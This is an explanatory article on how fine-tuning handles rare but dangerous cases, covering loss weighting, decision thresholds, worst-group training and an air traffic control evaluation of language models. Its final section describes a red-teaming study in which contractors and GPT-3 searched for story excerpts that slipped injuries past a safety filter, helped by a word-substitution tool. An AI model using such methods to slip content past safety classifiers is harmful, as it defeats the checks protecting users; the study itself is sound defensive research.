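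A note that the model misjudges badly affects the weights more than one it judges well. Each note pushes up the raw score of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. This value is 0.95 for a note describing a torn aorta and about 0.26 for an ordinary note. But there are 999 ordinary notes for every torn aorta, so the ordinary notes have a much larger combined effect.

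Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, measured this effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Each of their datasets had ten frequent classes and ten rare ones, many of them look-alikes. For food photographs, training used up to 750 pictures of each frequent dish and five of each rare one. On the fine-grained datasets, accuracy on the frequent classes approached 100% within one pass through the training data. Accuracy on the rare classes fell below the zero-shot level and stayed there, so fine-tuning added errors that the prompted model did not make. The drop was larger when a rare class had fewer training pictures and when it looked more like a frequent one.

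In a more extreme case, *Dr.LLM* (2025) trains a small add-on to choose whether a language model should skip, run or repeat each of its layers. About 95% of the training labels were "run". With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the add-on learned to choose "run" and was almost useless for "skip" and "repeat".

### Why a well-calibrated model can miss every emergency

Some of this preference for common classes is justified. If one dish really is 150 times as common as its look-alike, an unclear picture probably shows the common dish. For the same reason, even a perfectly trained model can make many harmful errors.

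A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, 10% of the notes to which it gives a 10% chance of an emergency turn out to be emergencies. If a calibrated model gives that probability to each of 1,000 ambiguous notes, 100 of them will be emergencies. The most likely answer for every note is "not an emergency", so software that always outputs the most likely answer will be right on 900 notes, an accuracy of 90%, but will miss all 100 emergencies.

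More training with the same loss won't fix this unless the notes contain clues the model doesn't yet use. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability equals the true one, and here it already does. Drawing answers at random according to their probabilities wouldn't help much either. The software would flag about 100 of the 1,000 notes, but only about ten of those would be emergencies, and accuracy would fall to 82%.

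The remedy is to change how the system turns probabilities into decisions. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, even when another answer is more probable. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

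Let p be the probability of an emergency. Raising an alarm is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Staying silent is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Raising the alarm is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

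If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. All 1,000 ambiguous notes have an estimated probability of emergency above that threshold, so the hospital now finds all 100 emergencies and has 900 false alarms. Counting each false alarm as one unit of harm, the total is 900 units, compared with 5,000 if it missed all 100 emergencies. Choosing the likelier of two answers means using a threshold of 50%, which is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful.

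Costs should all be measured from the same starting point. Elkan criticises a well-known credit dataset because its cost table doesn't do this. The same mistake is easy to make in triage, where a correct alarm takes up a bed just as a false one does. If every alarm costs 1 unit, correct or not, and a missed emergency costs 50, the threshold is 1/50, almost the same as before. But if a miss cost only twice as much as a false alarm, counting the bed in this way would raise the threshold from 33% to 50%.

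To apply a threshold, the hospital needs the model's probability for "emergency", not just its final answer. That probability also has to be accurate at around 2%, where the model may have seen few examples. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. For these classifiers, he suggests finding a working threshold by trial.

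Thresholds can also be applied to prompted models, and an instruction such as "if in doubt, choose the more urgent level" is a rough way of lowering one. In the comparison by Aljohani and colleagues, GPT-4o may therefore have downgraded fewer high-risk children than the fine-tuned Qwen because its effective threshold was lower, rather than because it was better at telling urgent patients from others. Setting both models to produce the same amount of over-triage would help separate these explanations.

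### Weighting the loss instead of moving the threshold

A developer can also build the costs into training by multiplying the loss on emergencies by a factor a. Suppose a group of similar notes each have a true probability p of being an emergency, and the model gives them all a probability q. The weighted loss on them averages

$$-\left[a\,p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\right]$$

This is lowest when ap/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which gives

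$$q = \frac{ap}{ap + 1 - p}$$

With a = 50 and p = 0.1, q is 5/5.9, or about 0.85. "Emergency" is now the most likely answer for all 1,000 ambiguous notes. In general, q is above 0.5 whenever p is above 1/(a + 1), which is 1/51 for a weight of 50. This is the same threshold as before, so in the ideal case the two methods lead to the same decisions. Elkan proved a general version of this result for changing the mix of training examples. To get a threshold of 1/51 from a learner that uses a threshold of 50%, the developer would keep every emergency and one in 50 of the other notes.

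The probabilities are different, though. A model trained with this weight reports an 85% risk for patients whose real risk is 10%, which would mislead a doctor who took the figure literally. A developer who knows the weight can correct the distortion by reversing the formula. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* reviews work on simpler statistical models that found the same problem. Duplicating or deleting cases to balance the data made the models catch more rare events but often inflated the risk estimates. In some studies, moving the threshold brought similar gains without inflating the estimates.

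When a model is too limited to fit all the data, weighting can change which distinctions it learns, whereas moving the threshold afterwards can't recover a distinction it never learned. Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that a straight line through curved data has to be wrong somewhere, and that weights affect where. A small model, or one fine-tuned with a very low-rank LoRA, might face the same kind of trade-off. If it can learn only some of the signs of danger, giving emergencies more weight makes it more likely to learn the signs that identify them.

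The benefit of weighting may disappear with larger networks. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of them gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. Once a network gives the correct label for every training example a probability close to 1, the loss on each example is close to zero, and multiplying it by a weight changes little. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later worked out the mathematics behind this in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments with consistent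 results. Developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few passes, so weights probably keep some of their effect, but this is worth checking when training for longer.

The way a loss applies its weights matters as well. In *Dr.LLM*, weighting the classes helped with "skip" but left the add-on unable to learn "repeat", which made up about 1% of the labels. Only the focal loss worked for both. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025), which used it because language models trained on unbalanced data had high accuracy but a low AUROC, gives the formula:

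$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, α is a class weight, and γ sets how much the loss reduces the weight of easy cases. If γ is 2, the extra factor is 0.01 for an easy case where p is 90%, and 0.90 for a torn aorta where p is 5%. The torn aorta then counts 90 times as much, relative to the easy case, as it would without the factor.

The most obvious drawback of weighting is false alarms. Suppose the hospital also sees 10,000 patients whose notes each carry a 3% chance of an emergency. With a weight of 50, the model would flag them all, finding 300 emergencies and raising 9,700 false alarms, or about 32 for each emergency. Under the assumed harms this is still worthwhile, since missing the 300 would do 15,000 units of harm. But the calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, and once the beds are full, further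 false alarms delay patients who really are urgent.

Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. *Adjusting Logit in Gaussian Form for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2023) warns that large weights can make a model overfit the rare classes and focus too much on mislabelled examples. With a weight of 50, a note about a sore throat that a nurse mistakenly recorded as an emergency counts as much as 50 ordinary notes. This is a concern in triage, where experts often disagree about the right level.

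Many developers set the weights by frequency, so that a class with a tenth of the examples gets ten times the weight. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the equivalent correction for a trained model, which is to subtract the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its score. In the Californian emergency data, where level 3 was about 100 times as common as level 1, this would multiply the odds of level 1 against level 3 by about 100. That factor depends only on how rare level 1 is, so it would be the same if level 1 were harmless. A developer who wants fewer harmful errors should base the weights on harm, as researchers have done with risk-weighted training in air traffic control.

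Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service often don't let customers change the loss. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) recommends adding more examples of the under-represented labels in that case. Repeating existing examples has much the same effect as weighting them, but it adds no new information. When Ben Baruch and colleagues repeated the rare pictures until every class was the same size, the share of rare birds that the model identified rose from 40.8% to 57.4%. The share of rare dishes rose less, from 65.7% to 69.9%. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that corrections based on frequency rely on the rare training examples resembling the rare cases the model will later be used on, and five examples can't show how varied those cases are.

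### Rare cases hidden inside a common label

To give a type of case more weight in training, a developer must know which examples belong to it. Often they don't, because one label covers several types and the dangerous type makes up only a small share of the examples. Level 2 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), for example, includes both patients with a torn aorta and chemotherapy patients with a fever. If the fever cases are much more common, giving level 2 more weight mostly trains the model on fevers.

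*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification. Its main example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, so a patient whose X-ray shows a drain is usually out of danger.

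A public collection of chest X-rays labels pneumothorax but not the drains used to treat it. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases an existing model missed had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the patient had one. The model's AUROC was 87% overall, 94% for patients with a drain and 77% for those without. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients who had already been treated. If the training data had the same mix, a weight of 50 on pneumothorax would still have left four treated cases for every untreated one.

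Models can also fail on a subgroup without misleading clues such as drains. In a second dataset, a model found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that serious disease is often less common than mild disease, so a failure on a small subgroup may do disproportionate harm.

If the developer does know the groups, worst-group training can target them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

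$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

For the hospital's notes, this objective would be 3.0, the loss on torn aortas, even though they make up only 0.1% of the data. In practice, the training software keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and multiplies each example's effect by its group's weight.

In one of their tests, a model had to tell waterbirds from land birds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for this task and two others. Weighting by group size means training drew equally often from every group.

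| Task | Ordinary training | Weighted by group size | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or land bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The improvement came with a drop of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy. On the sentence task, which used a fine-tuned BERT, weighting by group size did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

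Worst-group training also depended on stopping early or strongly limiting the size of the network's weights. Without either measure, it scored 41.1% on the worst group in the hair task, the same as ordinary training. Both networks had fitted almost all the training pictures, including the rare ones, without learning what set the rare groups apart. Because the pictures were already fitted, training had hardly any loss left to reduce on the worst group.

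Recent results with language models are weaker. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned four Llama models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to classify what patients and clinicians were doing in their messages. The groups were nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or making a decision together. Standard worst-group training lowered the F1 score of the three smaller models by an average of 1.9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A modified version, which adds weight to groups that remain difficult without reducing the weight of the others, raised average F1 by 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gain on mathematics problems, from 33.9% to 39.6% on the worst group, in what it calls a toy study. Sagawa and colleagues'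 gains may have been so much bigger because they chose tasks with a strong misleading clue, such as the background of a picture.

Worst-group training protects only the groups on the developer's list. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that there is always at least one group whose omission from the list means that either worst-group training serves the remaining groups no better than ordinary training would, or it can produce a model that does worse on the omitted group. The proof doesn't imply that every omitted group does worse.

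Several methods try to work without group labels. A common one, Just Train Twice, trains a model once, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first model got wrong. Those examples may belong to a hidden group, but they can also be mislabelled. Gourabathina and colleagues found that Just Train Twice could do substantially worse than ordinary training on records of heart patients when no group labels were available for tuning it. Their method concentrates on examples where the model gives the right answer a low probability, then adjusts only a small part of the final layer. It raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 points on the heart records and 6.1 points on intensive-care records. Both tests used small networks for tabular data, so the results may not apply to language models.

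Developers can also search for hidden groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the pneumothorax images into clusters, using the model's internal representation of each image. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors, a difference a radiologist could notice. The same technique failed to separate the groups in a set of bone X-rays. Such searches may fail because, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training encourages a network to discard details that seem irrelevant to the label. The feature that defines the failing group may then be missing from the representation. Hospital records don't always help either, because the groups on which medical models fail often don't match the information developers have about each patient, according to *Beyond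 Metadata* (2026).

### What fine-tuning teaches quickly and slowly

Fine-tuning quickly teaches a model the answer format and how annotators use common labels, since nearly every example shows the format and many show the same conventions. That may be why LoRA did so well with only 500 examples in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests. A rare distinction, by contrast, appears only in the few examples where it matters.

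The related superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training on text, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tested this by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They looked for the shortest program that could reach a given score with the model's help. The program could contain training examples, a small set of added weights or a prompt. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for a strong result.

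Critics of the hypothesis argue that on many tasks, performance stops improving only after a great deal of fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured average scores on mathematics, translation and following instructions. A short program can reach a high average while leaving out distinctions that matter in one case in a thousand. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes account for much, but not all, of what alignment training does.

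Fine-tuning teaches formats more easily than new facts, and *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning a model on new facts makes hallucinations worse.

Sometimes fine-tuning hides a model's existing ability to make a rare distinction but doesn't remove it. When Ben Baruch and colleagues removed fine-tuning's contribution to the model's internal computation while it answered, the share of rare dishes it identified rose from 67.9% to 89.2%, and the share of rare aircraft from 34.3% to 77.7%. When they instead changed the prompt to describe the classes in different words from those used in training, the model identified between 2.5 and 6.0 percentage points more of the rare cases on average, depending on the dataset, but up to 6.6 points fewer of the frequent ones.

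Weighting and worst-group training can't recover a distinction that the general model never had, and they can't help with a type of case that is missing from the training data. A modest training set may miss a rare type entirely. If a type makes up 0.1% of a hospital's notes, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of including none, and a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. Getting ten examples would take about 10,000 random notes, so a developer who knows that the type exists would do better to search the records for it.

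## Does fine-tuning remove dangerous errors or mainly common ones?

Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's errors and still leave most of the dangerous ones. In a 2026 test on air traffic control, fine-tuning cut one model's wrong risk ratings by four-fifths, but the model underrated dangers almost as often as it had with a detailed prompt. A smaller model underrated far fewer dangers after fine-tuning, though nobody tested it with the detailed prompt. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a filter on its own failures, which made further failures harder to find but didn't eliminate them.

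### The air traffic control study

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft by radio in short, regulated phrases. If a model mistakes "flight level 240" for "flight level 250", only one word is wrong, but the aircraft could end up 1,000 feet from where the controller expects it. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models get the most important parts of these messages right.

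The first task used transcripts of 500 real instructions from American and European air traffic. Five controllers labelled each one with the actions it ordered, such as a change of altitude or heading, and with details such as the aircraft's callsign, the runway and any condition ("after passing RIVER"). More than half of the instructions included a condition. A model had to recover all these labels from the text.

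To decide how much each detail matters, the researchers asked 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India to rate the severity of missing it, from 0 to 10. They then grouped the average ratings into weights:

| Detail | Weight |
|---|---|
| Callsign, altitude, runway | 1.0 |
| Heading, waypoint, taxiway | 0.8 |
| Condition | 0.5 |
| Radio frequency, speed | 0.4 |
| Name of the controller or unit | 0.2 |

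These weights are approximate. Controllers disagreed widely about conditions, and when asked about specific mistakes in the survey, they rated a wrong heading as worse than a wrong callsign, the reverse of the order in the table.

Chang and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave four of the models four prompts: a zero-shot prompt, one with added rules, one with worked examples, and a full prompt with both. They also fine-tuned small open models with LoRA, using 2,035 separate instructions for the first task.

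### The geometric score

A simple measure, which Chang and colleagues call the linear score, is the sum of the weights of the details the model got right, divided by the total weight. Its drawback is that several easy details can make up for a missed altitude.

Their main measure is a geometric score, which they calculate for each action in an instruction:

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(\epsilon + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

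Here w_i is the weight of detail i, and m_i is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if it didn't. The constant ε, set to 0.00001, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model misses the action altogether, the score for that action is zero.

A correct detail adds almost nothing to the sum, since log(1.00001) is close to zero. A missed one adds its weight times log(0.00001). If s is the share of the total weight that the model missed, the whole formula simplifies to about

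$$10^{-5s}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a model gives flight level 250 instead of 240. The altitude accounts for about 32% of the weight, so the linear score is 0.68. The geometric score is about 0.02.

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers asked controllers to rate how well 200 model outputs preserved the meaning of the instruction. Five controllers rated each output. The geometric score had a correlation of 0.68 with their ratings, compared with 0.59 for the linear score and 0.44 for ordinary F1, which treats every detail equally. Controllers therefore seem to agree that one serious mistake can spoil an otherwise accurate answer.

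### Whether the constant sets the severity

The constant 0.00001 in the geometric score appears to act as an adjustable setting for severity, although Chang and colleagues say the score needs none. This constant makes the exponent in the simplified formula 5, and a constant of 0.001 would make it 3.

The table shows the effect on another of the paper's examples, an instruction to turn to heading 240 and contact the tower on a new frequency. The callsign, heading, frequency and controller's name have a combined weight of 2.4.

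| Detail missed | Share of weight | Linear score | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's name | 8% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Frequency | 17% | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Heading | 33% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

A smaller constant therefore increases the penalty for every omission. The paper reports that varying the constant across four orders of magnitude changed neither the scores nor the rankings at the precision shown. The rankings may well have held, but the claim about the scores is hard to reconcile with the formula, because some outputs miss only minor details and earn partial credit that depends on the constant.

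The paper also tests an alternative formula, e^(−3 × missed weight), but favours the geometric score because the alternative contains an adjustable number, 3. However, the geometric score equals e^(−11.5 × missed share), so it also contains an adjustable number. The main difference is that the geometric score uses the missed share of the instruction's total weight rather than the missed weight itself. Missing the altitude therefore lowers the geometric score more in a short instruction, where the altitude makes up half the weight, than in a long one, where it makes up a fifth, even if the danger is the same.

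In the paper's other checks, weighting every detail equally instead of by the controllers' severity ratings barely changes the scores. GPT-5.4 goes from 0.541 to 0.530, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, goes from 0.109 to 0.106. The scores therefore depend mostly on whether the model missed anything at all. Making conditions optional has a much larger effect, raising GPT-5.4's score to 0.713. Across the eight zero-shot models, about half of the actions that scored below 0.10 had a missing condition.

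The order of the models is fairly stable. GPT-5.4 is first and Qwen3-8B last in every version, though some models in the middle change places. For example, Qwen-plus is slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini on the geometric score but behind it on the alternative formula.

The gap between F1 and the geometric score depends on the constant, so it doesn't directly measure how much F1 exaggerates reliability. GPT-5.4 has an F1 of 0.737 and a geometric score of 0.541. A simpler measure is the share of instructions where the model got every action and detail right, which was 44.2% for GPT-5.4 used zero-shot.

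### Plain and risk-weighted fine-tuning

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the first task in two ways. Plain fine-tuning used the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Risk-weighted fine-tuning multiplied each token's loss by a weight, with the highest weights on tokens for altitude, heading, runway and callsign.

| Model | Method | F1 | Geometric score | Instructions fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
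| GPT-5.4 | Zero-shot | 0.737 | 0.541 | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zero-shot | 0.667 | 0.487 | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Full prompt | 0.773 | 0.707 | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zero-shot | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full prompt | 0.684 | 0.489 | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain fine-tuning | 0.700 | 0.515 | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Risk-weighted fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.686 | 58.4% |

Plain fine-tuning did only slightly better than the full prompt on the same model. Risk-weighted fine-tuning did much better than either and nearly matched DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best prompted model. The researchers didn't try the full prompt on GPT-5.4, so a prompted model might score higher than 0.707. The full prompt also wasn't always the best. Averaged over the four models, worked examples scored 0.638 alone and 0.598 with rules.

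The weights may not account for all of the rise from 0.515 to 0.686, because the weighted version went through the training data three times and the plain version only twice. Ordinary F1 also rose, and the share of instructions where the model identified exactly the right set of actions went from 46.4% to 63.8%. An extra pass through the data could produce such a broad improvement. To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers would have to train both versions for the same number of passes.

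It is also unclear how much of the gain came from fewer dangerous mistakes. Headings improved most, with the share the model labelled correctly rising from 20.8% to 67.7%. But many heading errors in this test concern where one label ends and the next begins. The annotators split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action and a value, while models often labelled the whole phrase as the action. The four models in the prompt comparison, used zero-shot, labelled only 21% of headings correctly on average. Yet on 93 instructions with a numeric heading, each model kept the number in a sensible place in at least 69, and the best did so in 87. Fine-tuning on examples would quickly teach a model to split the phrase as the annotators did, which would raise the score without improving aircraft safety.

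### Judging pilots' readbacks

The second task is a better test of dangerous errors. Pilots read instructions back to the controller, who listens for mistakes. In one test case, the controller says "climb flight level three one zero" and the pilot answers "climb flight level four one zero". If nobody notices, the aircraft climbs 10,000 feet too high.

Chang and colleagues created 1,000 readbacks, 100 of each of ten types, and had the models classify each as correct or incorrect and rate how serious any error was.

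| Risk level | Types of readback |
|---|---|
| Correct | Exact; with filler words such as "uh"; with numbers phrased unusually |
| High | Wrong speed or frequency; speed or frequency left out; condition left out |
| Critical | Wrong altitude, heading or runway; one of these left out; wrong callsign |
| Extreme | Two or more critical errors together |

If r_i is the correct risk level for readback i and r̂_i is the model's answer, the paper defines the dangerous downgrade rate as

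$$\frac{|\{i : \hat r_i < r_i\}|}{N}$$

where N is the number of readbacks. All the fine-tuned models in this task used risk-weighted training, on 2,853 separate readbacks.

| Model | Method | Wrong risk level | Dangerous downgrade rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Zero-shot | 61.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Full prompt | 47.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Zero-shot | 67.0% | 24.0% |
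| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zero-shot | 35.4% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Full prompt | 12.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen-plus | Zero-shot | 47.0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-plus | Full prompt | 36.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zero-shot | 51.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full prompt | 46.0% | 4.9% |

With the full prompt, Qwen3-8B gives the wrong risk level to 474 of 1,000 readbacks. In 89 of these it underrates the risk (a downgrade), and in the other 385 it overrates the risk or gives an answer the software can't read. After fine-tuning, it makes only 94 errors, of which 83 are downgrades. Fine-tuning therefore removes 97% of the other errors but only 7% of the downgrades, which rise from about 19% of the model's errors to 88%.

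The fall from 8.9% to 8.3% is also too small to distinguish from chance, since the fine-tuned model's 95% interval is 5.6% to 11.5%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy, which rose from 52.6% to 90.6%, might assume that the tool had become much less likely to overlook a danger.

Fine-tuning reduced downgrades compared with zero-shot use. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 15.7% to 8.3%, although the full prompt alone achieved most of that reduction. Qwen3-4B's rate fell further, from 24.0% to 6.0%, but the researchers didn't test it with the full prompt, so we can't tell how much of that reduction a better prompt would have achieved. Downgrades made up 86% of Qwen3-4B's errors after fine-tuning, up from 36%, because its other errors fell by a larger proportion.

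### A problem with the published rates

The figures of 19% and 88% assume that the researchers calculated the downgrade rate as the paper defines it, which they may not have done. The published results for a third fine-tuned model, Llama-3.1-8B, show a downgrade rate of 8.0% but a wrong risk level in only 6.4% of cases. This is impossible under the paper's definition, because every downgrade is a wrong risk level.

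The numbers make more sense if the rate is a share of the faulty readbacks only. Almost every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 350 (31 out of 350 is 8.9%, and 29 out of 350 is 8.3%). These rates and the widths of the published confidence intervals would both fit a test of 500 readbacks, 350 of them faulty. Chang and colleagues don't say this, so this is an inference.

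On this reading, Qwen3-8B assigned 237 wrong levels out of 500 with the full prompt, of which 31 were downgrades. After fine-tuning, it assigned 47 wrong levels, of which 29 were downgrades. Downgrades therefore rose from 13% to 62% of all errors, a smaller increase than on the previous reading. For Qwen3-4B, they rose from 25% to 60%. On either reading, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B removed over 90% of the other errors but hardly any of the downgrades that remained with the full prompt.

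Unreadable answers are another source of uncertainty. The paper gives zero on the relevant measures to any answer that software can't parse, which is the worst possible score for accuracy but the best for the downgrade rate. A model that often broke the required format could therefore look safer than it was. The appendix specifies the format but doesn't report how many answers broke it. If the small models often broke it before fine-tuning, their earlier downgrade rates are too low, and fine-tuning helped more than the table suggests.

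### Which errors fine-tuning removed

Many of the errors that fine-tuning removed were probably disagreements about how to label risk. The zero-shot prompt instructed models to judge the risk from their own knowledge, but the correct answers followed a fixed table, in which a readback that leaves out a condition is always "high". When the researchers asked the 40 controllers about this case, half chose "high" and another 45% chose "critical" or "extreme". A model that answered "critical" would therefore be marked wrong even though many controllers would agree with it.

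The full prompt contained the table that links each type of error to a risk level, along with an instruction to follow the table exactly. This explains why GPT-4o-mini's downgrade rate fell from 45.9% to 4.9% without any training. Once a model has the table, most of the remaining difficulty is recognising the type of error.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B's remaining failures were in recognising errors. It misjudged whether a readback was correct in 7.0% of cases. Assuming that its risk levels matched its verdicts, false alarms can account for at most half of these cases, so more than half of its downgrades must have been faulty readbacks that it accepted as correct. The paper also reports a downgrade rate that accounts for how far each rating was too low. Comparing the two rates shows that the average downgrade was about one level, which mostly means that the model rated a "high" error as correct.

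One dangerous error is leaving out a condition. "Climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" differ by only two words, but a pilot who misses those words may climb into other traffic. Chang and colleagues report that models still had trouble with conditions after fine-tuning, partly because the training set had relatively few examples of them. This fits fine-tuning's general tendency to teach frequent distinctions first.

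The risk-weighted training may also have been too mild to prevent these errors. It gave examples with a "high" error a weight of 1.0 and correct readbacks a weight of 0.7, a ratio of 1.43. In the ideal case, this lowers the threshold for reporting a "high" error from 50% to 1/(1 + 1.43), or 41%. The ratio for an "extreme" error is 2.86, which gives a threshold of 26%. Both ratios are small compared with the 50 to 1 in the earlier emergency example. Since the researchers didn't try plain fine-tuning or larger weights on this task, we can't tell whether stronger weighting would have removed more downgrades.

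The prompted Qwen-plus had the fewest downgrades of any model in the table, at 2.3%, even though it gave the wrong risk level in 36% of cases. Most of its errors therefore overstated the risk, as GPT-4o's did in the children's triage study. Here too, the model may simply have had a lower threshold for reporting danger.

None of this would have shown up in the first task. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-plus had almost the same zero-shot geometric score on it, 0.338 and 0.343, but GPT-4o-mini's downgrade rate on readbacks was nine times Qwen-plus's.

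### How the test differs from live traffic

The researchers made the faulty readbacks by changing or deleting parts of correct ones, and 70% of the test set was faulty. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* reports that such errors are rare in real traffic. Chang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate how often errors would occur in live use. The fine-tuned models were also trained on the same ten types of error that appeared in the test, but real pilots may make other types.

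Over-rating errors would matter more in practice than in this test, because nearly all readbacks are correct. Suppose one readback in 100 is faulty, and a tool flags half of the faulty ones and 10% of the correct ones. It would raise about 20 false alarms for each real error it found, and controllers might start to ignore it. Reducing false alarms is therefore a benefit of fine-tuning, even when the number of missed errors stays the same.

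The models also worked from written text, whereas a live system would first have to transcribe radio speech. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a smaller study by the same group, found roughly a tenfold drop in performance under realistic voice conditions. Even with text input, its models tended to get runway names and limits on movement wrong when they had identified the action correctly.

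### Training on failures that people search for

Chang and colleagues trained their models on errors they had anticipated. In adversarial training, researchers instead search for inputs where the model fails, add them to the training data and train again. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They wanted a system that would continue a story without ever injuring a character. The task was a harmless stand-in for situations where a single failure would be catastrophic.

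One language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a second, much smaller model estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. If the probability was too high, the software rejected the sentence and had the first model write another. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model, the filter, on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. They counted each injury that the filter let through as a failure.

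They then attacked the filter in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter failed to detect. In the second, GPT-3 reworded those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on data that included the new examples. They kept the total amount of training data the same so that the filters would be comparable, and the new examples eventually made up 11% of it.

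Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Later filters were better at catching the examples that earlier ones had missed. Most attacks on the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the remaining failures mostly came from weaknesses that training hadn't removed.

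Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of 100,033 random excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final filters each missed two of these. Random testing could hardly have shown an improvement, since the original filter missed only two injuries.

The low miss rate on ordinary stories came mostly from the decision threshold. The final filter rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above 0.18%. If the estimates were accurate, that would be the right threshold for someone who considered a missed injury about 550 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the software could draw another sentence. An emergency department can't replace one patient with another, so false alarms are a much bigger problem there.

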